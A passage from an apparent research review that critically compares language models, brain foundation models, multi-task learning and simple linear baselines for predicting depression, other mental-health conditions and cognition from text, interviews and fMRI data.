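The ranking of methods can depend on where the text and labels come from. *Mental Disorders Detection in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kuzmin, Strepetov and colleagues, 2024) used two Russian datasets on depression. One had 557 essays, 110 of them by patients with a clinical diagnosis and the rest by volunteers presumed healthy. The other had social-media messages from 224 people, labelled by their scores on the Beck Depression Inventory.

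The hand-crafted inputs were 113 measures of grammar and vocabulary. The researchers gave these to a program that searched through 15 classification algorithms, so the resulting predictor need not have been linear. The table shows macro-F1 for the best model of each kind:

| Method | Essays, clinical diagnosis | Social media, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted language measures | 0.86 | 0.53 |
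| Weighted counts of words and word pairs | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-type network | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Language model tuned with LoRA | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Prompted language model | 0.68 | 0.66 |

On the clinical essays, hand-crafted measures came close to the best language model and beat the ordinary fine-tuned network. On social media they were little better than guessing, and the prompted model did best. The labels may explain part of this difference, since hospital patients and healthy volunteers differ more clearly than two groups of social-media users, but the essays were also longer and more numerous. The test sets had only 22 and 18 depressed people, and reporting only the best model of each kind favours the kinds with more candidates. All the language models had fewer than 10 billion weights, so the results for prompting are out of date.

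Labels taken from the platform can make the task much easier, because a model can score well by recognising the forum. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (Kim, Imieye and Yin, 2025) combined five collections of mental-health posts with posts from two general Reddit forums, one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute and one where they describe embarrassing mistakes. In a version updated in 2026, zero-shot GPT-5.5 classified about 98% of posts correctly. Logistic regression on frozen embeddings classified 84% correctly, and about 89% when LIWC scores were added.

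When Kim and colleagues instead predicted one of four severity levels within a single dataset, the best accuracy was 58%. In the method that achieved this, GPT-5.5 wrote a short summary of the person's mental state, a frozen network turned the summary into an embedding, and logistic regression predicted the level. Asking the language model for the level directly worked much worse. The pretrained models supplied useful features, but a linear model trained on thousands of labelled posts was better than the language model at learning where the dataset's creators had set the boundaries between levels.

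The choice of method may matter little when there are many posts and the categories are broad. In *Efficient or Powerful?*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified posts from a public collection with labels such as "normal", "anxiety" and "suicidal". Logistic regression and other conventional models, using 1,000 weighted word counts, performed about as well as deep networks, including a fine-tuned version of the compact language model ALBERT.

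### Language models and clinicians' ratings

Clinicians' ratings are a better standard than forum membership, though not a perfect one. *ADAPTS* (2026), a paper on rating symptoms with language models, cites evidence that clinician-rated scales often show larger and more reliable effects than self-reports in the same trials.

The largest recent test on such ratings used 1,602 interviews from clinical trials. Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026), in *The MADRS Pipeline*, estimated scores on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, in which a clinician rates ten symptoms from 0 to 6. Their system works in three steps:

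1. Speech-recognition software transcribes the interview, which lasts about 40 minutes.
2. GPT-4.1 finds the passages that concern each of the ten symptoms.
3. A fine-tuned network reads each passage and rates that symptom.

The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1,100 interviews and tested it on 251 from other patients. The rank correlation between the system's total scores and the experts' was 0.87. General-purpose RoBERTa did better than similar networks pretrained on clinical or mental-health text. Fine-tuning can evidently work with about a thousand interviews, although each came with ten ratings instead of a single diagnosis.

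The task is also easier than detecting depression in ordinary conversation, because the clinicians followed a script that covers every symptom and the experts rated the same recordings that the system received. A correlation of 0.87 shows that the system can score an interview much as an expert would, but not that it could find depression when nobody has asked about sleep, appetite or suicidal thoughts.

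Prompting alone may be enough for some clinical ratings. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) tested open-weight language models on interviews in which clinicians took patients' histories. The models predicted experts' ratings of depression severity well without further training. For dementia, they needed a regression on explicitly extracted features to do comparably well, possibly because people can describe a low mood, while dementia often shows in how they speak. Adding structured symptom ratings, language measures and the positions of pauses improved the predictions further, so expert-designed inputs still helped.

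These clinical tests do not cover the strongest current models. Fodor and colleagues compared their network with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since overtaken. Some newer models have been tested on self-reported symptoms. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, a model with 27 billion weights, to predict PHQ-9 scores from people's conversations with an AI mental-health service. They had 3,111 questionnaire scores and used other models to estimate more, which brought the training set to 5,524 users. On 422 new users, its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with actual scores, and the AUC for a score of 10 or more was 0.88. All the authors work for Slingshot AI, a company in this field.

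### How much a prompted rating depends on the prompt

A prompted model can rank patients well but still flag the wrong number of them. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each one scored the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Their AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75.

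Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. But out of 100 people like those in the corpus, Qwen would flag 24 and Mistral 80, when about 30 had scores above the questionnaire's threshold. In the prompts that asked for answers from A to D, merely reversing the order of the letters changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

Two randomly chosen raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of the participants. Lin then used 40 labelled participants to adjust each rater's threshold so that it flagged about the right share of people. Average accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement fell to 20%. Results on 86 new interviews were very similar. Prompting therefore removes the need to estimate weights, but a clinic would still need some labelled patients of its own to set the threshold.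 Even 75% is modest, because calling everybody "not depressed" would be right about 70% of the time.

Prompted models have one advantage on this corpus. Without labels to train on, they cannot learn the shortcut that Burdisso and colleagues found in the interviewer's questions. When Lin gave the models only the interviewer's words, the median AUC was 0.59.

### Test data in the pretraining

A zero-shot result is a fair test only if the answers were not in the model's pretraining data. This is a serious concern for Reddit posts, because the web page shows the forum's name next to the post, and a model that learned the page could have learned the label with the text. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 98% may therefore partly reflect memorisation. Its poor results on severity suggest that it had not memorised those labels, although they were also public.

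Language models may also have seen parts of DAIC-WOZ in training, since researchers have used the corpus for more than a decade and may have published excerpts. *Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prompted 21 language models to analyse its interviews theme by theme before giving a verdict. This method beat simpler prompts on nearly all the models and also outperformed language models trained for the task. Memorised transcripts could raise the scores of both kinds of prompt, so the comparison between prompts is more trustworthy than the scores.

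Private recordings are less likely to have been in a pretrained model's training data. The trial interviews are confidential, and Chen and colleagues ran GPT-OSS on their own computers so that no patient data left those machines. The AUC of 0.77 on primary-care visits is therefore less likely to reflect memorized data than the 98% on Reddit, though the visits were also a harder task.

### Speech embeddings

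Frozen embeddings have not clearly replaced hand-crafted features for speech. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) compared the hand-crafted eGeMAPS features with embeddings from Wav2Vec2, a network pretrained on recorded speech and fine-tuned to recognise emotion in English podcasts. Models using eGeMAPS lost little or no performance when transferred to people with multiple sclerosis in a different corpus and language, while models using Wav2Vec2 embeddings got worse.

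This is weak support for eGeMAPS, because its models' accuracy was too low to fall much. With boosted trees, their balanced accuracy averaged between 54% and 58%. Replacing the long embedding with the network's own ratings of a few emotional dimensions gave slightly better results overall. The paper attributes this to the embedding's large number of dimensions, a problem that Ganesan and colleagues had reduced with principal components.

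*A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) reports that a simple model with a suitable subset of acoustic features matched or beat more complex systems on the extended DAIC-WOZ corpus. It also warns that deep speech systems may be unreliable, which is consistent with the leakage that Sha and colleagues found in earlier work. But choosing the subset on a heavily reused corpus may have inflated the simple model's result.

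### Brain foundation models and cognition

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including people's descriptions of their own moods. Brain models have much less data to learn from, and recordings of brain activity are very noisy. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three foundation models for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen, had learned features that predict cognitive ability.

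The baseline was kernel ridge regression on functional connectivity. It predicts a new person's score from their similarity to each person in the training data:

predicted score = *α*₁*k*(*x*, *x*₁) + *α*₂*k*(*x*, *x*₂) + … + *α*ₙ*k*(*x*, *x*ₙ)

Here *x* is the new person's table of connectivity values, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tables of the people in the training set, and *k* is the correlation between two tables. The model estimates one *α* per person under a ridge penalty, so it can use 80,000 connectivity values without freely fitting a separate weight to each. With this *k*, the prediction is still a weighted sum of the connectivity values once each person's table is standardised.

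The table shows results for 955 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study. The models predicted a cognitive score that summarised 58 behavioural measures. Each foundation model has its own baseline, calculated from the same brain regions and preprocessing as the model's input. For each foundation model, the table gives the highest correlation from any method of reading out the model.

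| Foundation model | Correlation using the model | Correlation using connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, 111 million weights | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| BrainLM, 650 million weights | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Brain-JEPA | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| BrainMass | 0.45 | 0.50 |

On a second dataset, of 876 people who watched a film in the scanner, BrainLM reached at most 0.18, compared with about 0.31 for connectivity. The larger version of BrainLM did slightly worse than the smaller one on both datasets.

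Marraffini and colleagues blame the pretraining objective. BrainLM learns to fill in hidden stretches of the signal by minimising squared error. Most of the variation in an fMRI signal comes from sources such as heartbeat, breathing, head movement and scanner drift. If these made up 95% of the variance, a model could remove 95% of its possible error without capturing anything related to cognition. Brain-JEPA predicts an internal representation of the hidden parts instead of the signal, but it learns that representation from the same noisy input.

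BrainMass is a partial exception because its input is the connectivity table, a hand-crafted summary that already excludes much of the irrelevant variation. It still predicted slightly worse than ridge regression on the same table.

Marraffini and colleagues compared BrainLM's reconstructed signals with the originals to locate the loss. The reconstructions partly preserved the correlations between pairs of regions but largely destroyed co-skewness, the average product of three regions' standardised signals, which can reveal joint activity that pairwise correlations miss. The error in co-skewness was 2.6 to 6.2 times the original quantity.

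They then fine-tuned BrainLM to preserve connectivity. This raised the smaller model's correlation on the Human Connectome Project from 0.03 to 0.33, using connectivity calculated from its reconstructed signals. Measuring connectivity along the directions that best captured co-skewness raised it to 0.38, and fine-tuning on the project's own scans raised it to 0.39, the same as the baseline. The architecture can therefore carry the relevant information. But this fine-tuning trained the network to reproduce the baseline's own features, so it could at best be expected to match the baseline. The network's embeddings remained almost useless for predicting cognition.

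A linear method did better than both. Marraffini and colleagues projected the original signals onto directions chosen for co-skewness and then calculated connectivity, which raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.57 on one version of the Human Connectome Project data. An expert's choice of brain regions changed the result more than the new method did, since connectivity alone gave 0.39 with one brain atlas and 0.54 with another. None of these experiments tried to predict a psychiatric diagnosis.

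### Diagnoses and momentary brain states

Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) did include diagnoses in *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*. They built a benchmark, Brainmarks, and a family of models, CortexMAE, pretrained on 2,058 hours of scans from 980 people. The main version flattens the brain's surface into a two-dimensional image, so a standard image network can process a scan like a video.

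To predict diagnoses and sex, the researchers trained a logistic regression on each model's frozen embeddings and averaged the balanced accuracy over 100 random splits. The baseline was the same regression trained on connectivity among 400 brain regions. They also used single 16-second clips to predict which of 21 conditions a person was in, such as listening to a story or tapping a finger, and which of 24 kinds of object the person was looking at. The table gives plain accuracy for these two tasks.

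| Task | People | Connectivity | Range of ten foundation models | CortexMAE, flat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 826 | 59.8% | 48.5–62.0% | 61.4% |
| ADHD | 430 | 57.0% | 56.8–61.1% | 59.2% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 410 | 58.6% | 51.6–70.7% | 62.4% |
| Parkinson's disease | 662 | 58.0% | 52.7–61.4% | 58.8% |
| Sex | 584 | 81.9% | 49.3–87.4% | 87.4% |
| Current condition | 614 | 82.4% | 63.6–98.9% | 98.9% |
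| Object in view | 8 | 7.4% | 7.7–31.0% | 31.0% |

No foundation model reliably beat connectivity across the four diagnoses, and the ranking of the models changed from one disorder to the next. The flat-map version of CortexMAE was ahead on all four, but by only 0.8 to 3.8 points, and with test groups of 41 to 124 people, such differences are hard to tell from chance. No model exceeded 62% balanced accuracy on autism or ADHD, the two psychiatric diagnoses.

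Seven of the ten models beat connectivity at identifying the current condition, and all ten beat it at identifying the object in view, though some only barely. One reason is that the training data contained at least 19,000 clips for each task, compared with one scan per person for a diagnosis. Lane and colleagues could therefore put a more flexible, attention-based classifier on top of the embeddings. The connectivity baseline also suits these tasks poorly, because correlations calculated from 16 seconds of signal are very noisy and discard the order of events.

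Pretraining on brain data may contribute little to the advantage. A network pretrained only on ordinary videos identified the current condition in 95.8% of clips and the object in 24.3%, better than every earlier fMRI foundation model in the benchmark. It was no better than those models at diagnosing autism, with a balanced accuracy of 53.3%.

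## When deep multi-task learning helps

Multi-task learning trains one model to predict several outcomes, such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in the hope that the features it learns from outcomes with many labelled cases will also predict the rarer ones. The extra information comes from other labels, whereas a pretrained model's comes from other people's texts or scans.

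### Shared and task-specific layers

A typical multi-task network has some layers that all the tasks share, followed by separate layers for each task. The shared layers turn a person's features into a list of intermediate numbers, and each task's own layers turn that list into a prediction. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise a weighted sum of the errors:

total loss = Σ *c*ₜ*L*ₜ

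The sum runs over the *T* tasks. *L*ₜ is the average error on task *t* among the people who have a label for it, and *c*ₜ is a weight the researcher chooses. A person without a label for one task drops out of only that task's term. If one clinic recorded PTSD and another recorded depression, data from both could train the shared layers, even if no patient had both labels.

The possible saving is easiest to calculate for linear tasks. Fitted separately, each task needs *p* weights. Suppose instead that every task's weights are a mixture of the same *k* directions, where a direction is a weighted sum of the features. One direction might reflect general distress and another poor sleep. The directions need *pk* weights in total, or *pk*/*T* per task, and each task needs *k* more numbers for its own mixture:

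parameters per task = *pk*/*T* + *k*

With 100 features and three shared directions, ten tasks need 33 parameters each instead of 100. Three tasks would need 103 each, so sharing would save nothing. It also would not restrict the model, because three directions can reproduce any three sets of weights.

With 150 people per task, cutting the number of parameters from 100 to 33 would lower the excess error from 204% of the noise variance to about 28%, according to the least-squares formula used earlier. This is a rough estimate because the formula treats the 33 parameters as if they were ordinary features.

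A penalty on the squared weights can encourage tasks to share even when a network has more shared units than tasks. Many networks do, so counting parameters would suggest that sharing saves nothing. In a linear network, the penalty for two tasks with identical weights is 29% smaller if they share one direction than if each has its own.

### More outcomes or more people

Multi-task learning helps most when the extra labels come from additional people. Suppose ten outcomes have the same true weights, so a researcher can average them. If the same 150 people supply all ten, a bad day may affect every questionnaire a person fills in, making the noise in the outcomes correlated. If that correlation is 0.5 for each pair of outcomes, averaging lowers the noise variance only to 55% of its original value. The table shows the excess error with 100 features, as a percentage of one outcome's noise variance.

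| Training data | Excess error |
|---|---|
| One outcome, 150 people | 204% |
| Ten outcomes, same 150 people, noise correlated at 0.5 | 112% |
| Ten outcomes, same 150 people, independent noise | 20% |
| Ten outcomes, a different 150 people for each | 7% |

A small study may therefore gain little from adding a second depression questionnaire. It could gain much more from adding another study's anxiety patients, if the same features predict both depression and anxiety.

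### Negative transfer

Sharing can also make predictions worse, which researchers call negative transfer. It happens when the tasks need different features or weights and training gives the shared layers a compromise between them.

A simple case is pooling the data from two tasks, with 150 people for each, to fit one linear model. Let *v* be the variance of the difference between the two tasks' true scores. The pooled model's weights are about halfway between the two tasks' true weights, which adds a squared bias of *v*/4. With 10 features, separate models have an excess error of 7.2% of the noise variance, and pooling would halve this if the tasks were identical. Pooling increases error once *v* exceeds about 14% of the noise variance. With 100 features, separate models overfit so badly that pooling helps until *v* reaches about four times the noise variance.

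Negative transfer is therefore most likely for tasks that already have enough data. The same calculation shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Suppose the features explain 20% of the variance in each outcome but the two tasks have nothing in common. With 100 features, pooling still lowers the excess error from 204% to about 69%, but predicting the average for everybody would give 25%. So a multi-task model can beat an overfitted single-task model without learning anything useful from the other task, which is why it also needs to beat a well-regularised linear model.

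A large task can also dominate the shared layers. If 2,400 people have an anxiety label and 190 have a PTSD label, training will adjust those layers mostly to reduce errors on anxiety. Researchers can raise the weight *c*ₜ of the smaller task or sample its cases more often, but giving a high weight to very few cases makes the model more likely to overfit to them.

### Ten tasks on Twitter

Benton, Mitchell and Hovy (2017) ran the best-known test in mental health, reported in *Multitask Learning for Mental Health Conditions with Limited Social Media Data*. They combined several collections of Twitter data into a dataset of 9,611 users, about half of them controls with no known condition. The diagnoses were self-stated. For example, a user counted as having bipolar disorder after posting that they had been diagnosed with it, and a human annotator checked the statement.

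Every model received the same input, so the study compares models while holding the features constant. The input was the relative frequencies of 5,000 common character sequences, each one to five characters long, in a user's whole Twitter history, which averaged 3,521 tweets. The sequences were neither chosen by experts for their psychological meaning nor learned by a network.

Benton and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a single-task network with two hidden layers for each condition. Their multi-task network had a shared first hidden layer and a separate second layer for each task, with about as many parameters as the single-task network. It predicted suicide attempts, seven diagnoses, whether the user had any condition, and gender. They tuned the penalty on squared weights for every model and tested the models on users left out of training.

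The table shows the AUCs from the paper's results table, because the paper's text swaps the multi-task and logistic regression figures for bipolar disorder.

| Condition | Users with it | Multi-task network | Logistic regression | Single-task network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 191 | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.667 |
| Bipolar disorder | 234 | 0.752 | 0.723 | 0.552 |
| Panic disorder | 263 | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.631 |
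| Suicide attempt | 1,208 | 0.835 | 0.817 | 0.810 |
| Depression | 1,400 | 0.769 | 0.763 | 0.749 |
| Anxiety | 2,407 | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.777 |

The multi-task network beat the single-task network by 0.09 to 0.20 for the three conditions with fewer than 300 users, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 for the three with more than 1,200. This matches the theory, since other tasks' labels should help most when a task has few of its own.

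The gain over logistic regression was much smaller, at 0.006 to 0.029, and did not clearly depend on the number of cases. Logistic regression beat the single-task network on all six conditions. Sharing mostly made up for the flexible network's poorer performance in small samples, and added a small improvement over logistic regression.

Even that small addition is uncertain. Benton and colleagues trained on three-fifths of the users, tuned on one-fifth and tested on one-fifth. The test set would have held about 38 users with PTSD and 47 with bipolar disorder, which gives each of those AUCs a standard error of about 0.04. The researchers resampled the test users and found the differences for the three rarest conditions significant, but this does not show how much the results would change with different training users or starting weights.

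The multi-task network also differed from each logistic regression in two ways, because it was nonlinear and learned from ten sets of labels instead of one. The study did not include a linear multi-task model, which would have shown how much of the gain needed a deep network.

### Which extra tasks helped

Benton and colleagues retrained the multi-task network with different sets of extra tasks. The table gives the AUC for four of the conditions. "Any condition" is the task of distinguishing users with any of the conditions from controls.

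| Extra tasks | Anxiety | Bipolar | Depression | Suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions and gender | 0.813 | 0.752 | 0.769 | 0.835 |
| All conditions | 0.786 | 0.743 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Any condition only | 0.763 | 0.740 | 0.759 | 0.797 |
| Any condition, mood disorders | 0.756 | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.804 |
| Any condition, anxiety disorders | 0.770 | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.792 |
| Any condition, the four conditions shown | 0.750 | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.817 |
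| None (single-task network) | 0.777 | 0.552 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| None (logistic regression) | 0.791 | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.817 |

Benton and colleagues attribute the gains for bipolar disorder and PTSD to comorbidity, the tendency of conditions to occur together. Of the users with bipolar disorder, 64% were also labelled with anxiety and 51% with depression. Yet adding only the "any condition" task raised the AUC for bipolar disorder from 0.552 to 0.740, 94% of the total gain. The improvement may have come more from a general signal separating users with any condition from controls than from labels for specific related disorders.

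If so, the network may be better at detecting distress than at detecting bipolar disorder. The paper describes false alarms as controls whom the model labels as diagnosed, and a general detector of distress would do well at separating diagnosed people from controls. It would do much worse at telling bipolar disorder from depression, which is the task a psychiatrist faces.

The table also shows signs of negative transfer. For anxiety, training with any of the four smaller sets of extra tasks gave a lower AUC than the single-task network, and for suicide attempts, three of the four did. These losses were between 0.006 and 0.027, so chance may explain some of them, but they are about as large as the multi-task network's gains over logistic regression.

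Adding gender raised the AUC for anxiety by 0.027 and changed the other three AUCs by less than 0.01, although only 1,101 users had a gender label. Without gender, the multi-task network did slightly worse than logistic regression on anxiety. The researchers note that the effect of gender was not significant for most tasks.

### The schizophrenia exception and the revised paper

In Benton, Mitchell and Hovy's revised version, *Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health using Social Media Text*, the single-task network had the highest AUC for schizophrenia, an exception that the first version does not discuss. Only 5% of the users with schizophrenia were also labelled with anxiety and 12% with depression, so training on those large tasks may have helped little. But the overlap was similarly low for suicide attempts (4% and 12%), for which the multi-task network was the best model, so low comorbidity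 is at most part of the explanation.

The exception also depends on the measure. When the researchers set each model's threshold to wrongly flag 10% of controls, the multi-task network detected the largest share of cases for every condition, including schizophrenia.

Both versions report the same table of AUCs but interpret it differently. The first claims to establish "for the first time" the potential of deep learning for predicting mental health from online text, and calls the gains for rare conditions "clear evidence". The revision calls the work "initial groundwork" and emphasizes suicide risk more. It also omits a chart of F1 scores, where the first version had called the multi-task network's advantage over logistic regression "less clear". Because F1 depends on the threshold, a model can have a higher AUC and still classify users no better.

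The single-task network was deep, but it had a lower AUC than logistic regression on every condition in the tables. The AUCs therefore do not support the conclusion, drawn in both versions, that most of the modelling power comes from deep architectures. The researchers also tried four shared layers on a separate dataset and saw no improvement over one.

### Treating each person as a task

In research on daily mood, each task is often a person instead of a disorder. Jaques, Taylor and colleagues (2017) adapted their models to individuals in *Personalized Multitask Learning for Predicting Tomorrow's Mood, Stress, and Health* and reported that accuracy improved by 13–23%. The idea is that two students may react differently to a short night's sleep, but a model can still learn from both.

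Only one of the three methods they used was a deep network. Another was a kernel method, and the third was hierarchical Bayes. In its simplest linear form, hierarchical Bayes gives person *i* a set of weights **w**ᵢ and minimises:

Σ (errors for person *i*) + λ × Σ |**w**ᵢ − **w̄**|²

Here **w̄** is the average set of weights across people. The model shrinks each person's weights towards this average, rather than towards zero as ridge regression does. Someone with three days of data gets weights close to the average, while someone with three months of data can get weights further from it. A linear model can therefore share information across tasks without a deep network.

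*Predicting Tomorrow's Mood, Health, and Stress Level using Personalized Multitask Learning* (Jaques, Rudovic and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result with continuous scores. A multi-task network and a personalised Gaussian process, another kernel method, both did significantly better than non-personalised versions. *Personalized wellbeing prediction using behavioral, physiological and weather data* (Yu, Klerman and colleagues, 2019) describes linear multi-task models and deep models that predict students' wellbeing up to a week ahead. The two types can't be compared directly because they were scored on different forms of the outcome.

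The bigger difficulty is that the baseline is a generic model, which lacks the personalised model's information about whose mood it is predicting. As with the student data that Feng and colleagues used, that information can improve predictions even if the model learns nothing from sleep or phone use.

In *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They followed a design that Jaques, Taylor and others used in 2015, which labelled the top 30% of all mood scores as high and the bottom 30% as low. They applied it to their own mood and wellbeing data from 27 people and to stress ratings from 44 students in the existing StudentLife dataset, so their results do not directly test the 2017 models.

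| Outcome | Same people in training and test | Unseen people | Same people, labels relative to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | 66% | 47% | 52% |
| Negative mood | 61% | 42% | 56% |
| Wellbeing | 68% | 46% | 51% |
| Stress | 62% | 50% | 56% |

Accuracy fell to chance or below for unseen people. It also fell when the researchers labelled each person's days as high or low relative to that person, which removes the advantage of recognising the person. In a separate regression analysis of the three mood and wellbeing scores, a model given only the person's identity had an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.66. The same kind of model given features from people's texts reached 0.25 to 0.48.

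A personalised model is meant for people it already has data on, so testing it on later days from the same people is legitimate. A fair test compares it with a rule that predicts each person's own average or repeats their last score. The model has no personal labels for a new user. Luo, Deznabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic clustering via branched deep learning enhances personalization of stress prediction*, list this "cold start" problem among the obstacles to predicting stress from phone data.

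### Sharing a pretrained language model

Later multi-task work on text often starts from a pretrained language model such as BERT instead of random weights. The shared layers then contain useful features before training on any mental-health labels, so the extra tasks may help less.

In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested this with six tasks from four collections of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Qwen-3, a language model with 4 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone. They used LoRA so that only about 0.1% of the weights could change. Their loss was a weighted sum over the tasks, as in the formula above. For each task, it combined the usual classification error with a term that rewards balanced accuracy. They sampled tasks by weight so that large tasks would not dominate.

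They also fine-tuned six copies of the same model, each on one task. The table compares each copy's balanced accuracy on its task with that of the multi-task model.

| Task | Data | Single-task model | Multi-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 715 posts | 83% | 81% |
| Depression, yes or no | 3,553 posts | 75% | 73% |
| Depression, four levels | The same 3,553 posts | 37% | 38% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 379 posts | 63% | 61% |
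| Suicide risk, yes or no | 500 users | 47% | 60% |
| Suicide risk, five levels | The same 500 users | 24% | 26% |

On their own tasks, the single-task models did better than the multi-task model three times and worse three times, although the paper describes the multi-task model as consistently better. Five of the six differences were only one or two points. Without the yes-or-no suicide-risk task, the single-task models would have been slightly ahead on average.

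That one large gain is hard to interpret. The single-task model scored below chance, so even random guessing would have improved on it, and the test set had only about 100 users. The yes-or-no labels are also a simplified version of the five-level labels for the same 500 users. If a user was in the test set for one task but in the training set for the other, the multi-task model could have learned that user's label during training. The paper does not state whether the two tasks used the same split, or whether the split kept each author's posts together.

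The model trained only on stress reached 68% at detecting suicidal thoughts, higher than both the model trained for that task and the multi-task model. The test set had about 76 posts, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues compared Menta with other language models but not with a linear model on word counts or frozen embeddings. They also compared single-task with multi-task training on the same base model, which isolates the effect of sharing better than many studies do, and found little benefit. They cite a 2022 model by Sarkar and colleagues that predicted depression and anxiety together from Reddit posts and beat single-task baselines, but that is a weak test if those baselines overfit as badly as the Twitter networks did.

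### Meta-matching for brain data

Researchers can also complete the multi-task training on a large dataset before a small study begins. He and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called meta-matching, in 2022. *A Brain Graph Foundation Model* (2025) describes it as freezing the whole trained network and fitting a light linear model to its outputs. It works as follows:

1. Researchers train a network to predict many outcomes from brain data in a large dataset such as the UK Biobank.
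2. They run the network on each person in the small study, which gives a predicted value for every one of those outcomes.
3. They fit a linear regression that predicts the new outcome from these predicted values.

If a network had been trained on a large dataset to predict 60 outcomes, a small study could use those 60 predictions as its features. It would then estimate 60 weights and a constant, instead of a weight for each of 4,950 connectivity values. With 150 patients, fitting 60 weights by least squares would still add 67% of the noise variance to the expected squared error on new patients, so the study would need to penalize the weights. The outcomes in the large dataset must also be related to the new one. A network trained to predict age and grip strength would help little with depression if the brain differences linked to depression had little in common with those linked to age and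 grip strength.

Meta-matching uses labels to train its shared layers, whereas most brain foundation models use self-supervised pretraining. Training a network to predict people's characteristics can help it ignore the heartbeat and head movement in an fMRI signal.

Meta-matching keeps a linear predictor but replaces its inputs with predictions from a deep network trained on a large dataset. The network was not trained on anyone in the small study, so the test of generalisation can be fair. But the comparison with ridge regression trained only on the small study is unequal, because meta-matching also uses data from thousands of labelled people in the large dataset. If meta-matching predicts better, the reason may be the extra people rather than the network's depth. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training ridge regressions on the same outcomes in the large dataset and using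 their predictions as inputs in the same way.

### A billion synthetic brain samples

*BrainPFN* (Barbano and Wassermann, 2026) applies TabPFN's method to brain connectivity and pretrains a network on invented outcomes instead of real behavioural scores. The pretraining used about 7,700 real connectivity tables from about 4,900 people in 300 public studies. For each practice task, a program picked some of these tables, invented a rule linking connectivity to an outcome, added noise and hid some of the results. The network trained on about a billion samples made this way.

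This is an extreme form of multi-task learning, since the practice tasks share all the network's weights and differ only in their examples.

Barbano and Wassermann tested BrainPFN on four cohorts of 597 to 1,198 people, none of whom were in the pretraining data. They gave BrainPFN and ridge regression the same small groups of labelled people and compared their predictions for others in the cohort. With 20 or fewer labelled people, BrainPFN was significantly better than ridge in all four cohorts, averaged over 85 outcomes that included cognition, personality, age and sex. None of the earlier brain foundation models they tested beat ridge consistently, and neither did the second version of TabPFN. With more labelled people, BrainPFN remained competitive with the strongest baselines, but its advantage was clearest in the smallest samples.

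The invented rules were all functions of the kind kernel ridge regression fits. The researchers chose them because that method is among the best for real behavioural scores. The design allows both linear and curved rules, but by default the network trained only on curved ones, generated with a Laplace kernel. BrainPFN therefore learned to combine many ridge-like models according to how well each fits the examples. Its success shows that pretraining can improve on ridge's regularisation when data are extremely scarce. It is not evidence that a network found better features in the scans, because BrainPFN's input was a hand-crafted connectivity table compressed to 100 principal components.

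The ridge baseline could have been stronger. Barbano and Wassermann chose one penalty strength in preliminary tests and used it throughout, although the best penalty depends on how noisy an outcome is. They also averaged only over outcomes where at least one model reached a correlation of 0.1. The cohorts came from healthy or general populations and no outcome was a psychiatric diagnosis, so the advantage at 20 people has not been tested on the patients for whom such small samples are most common.
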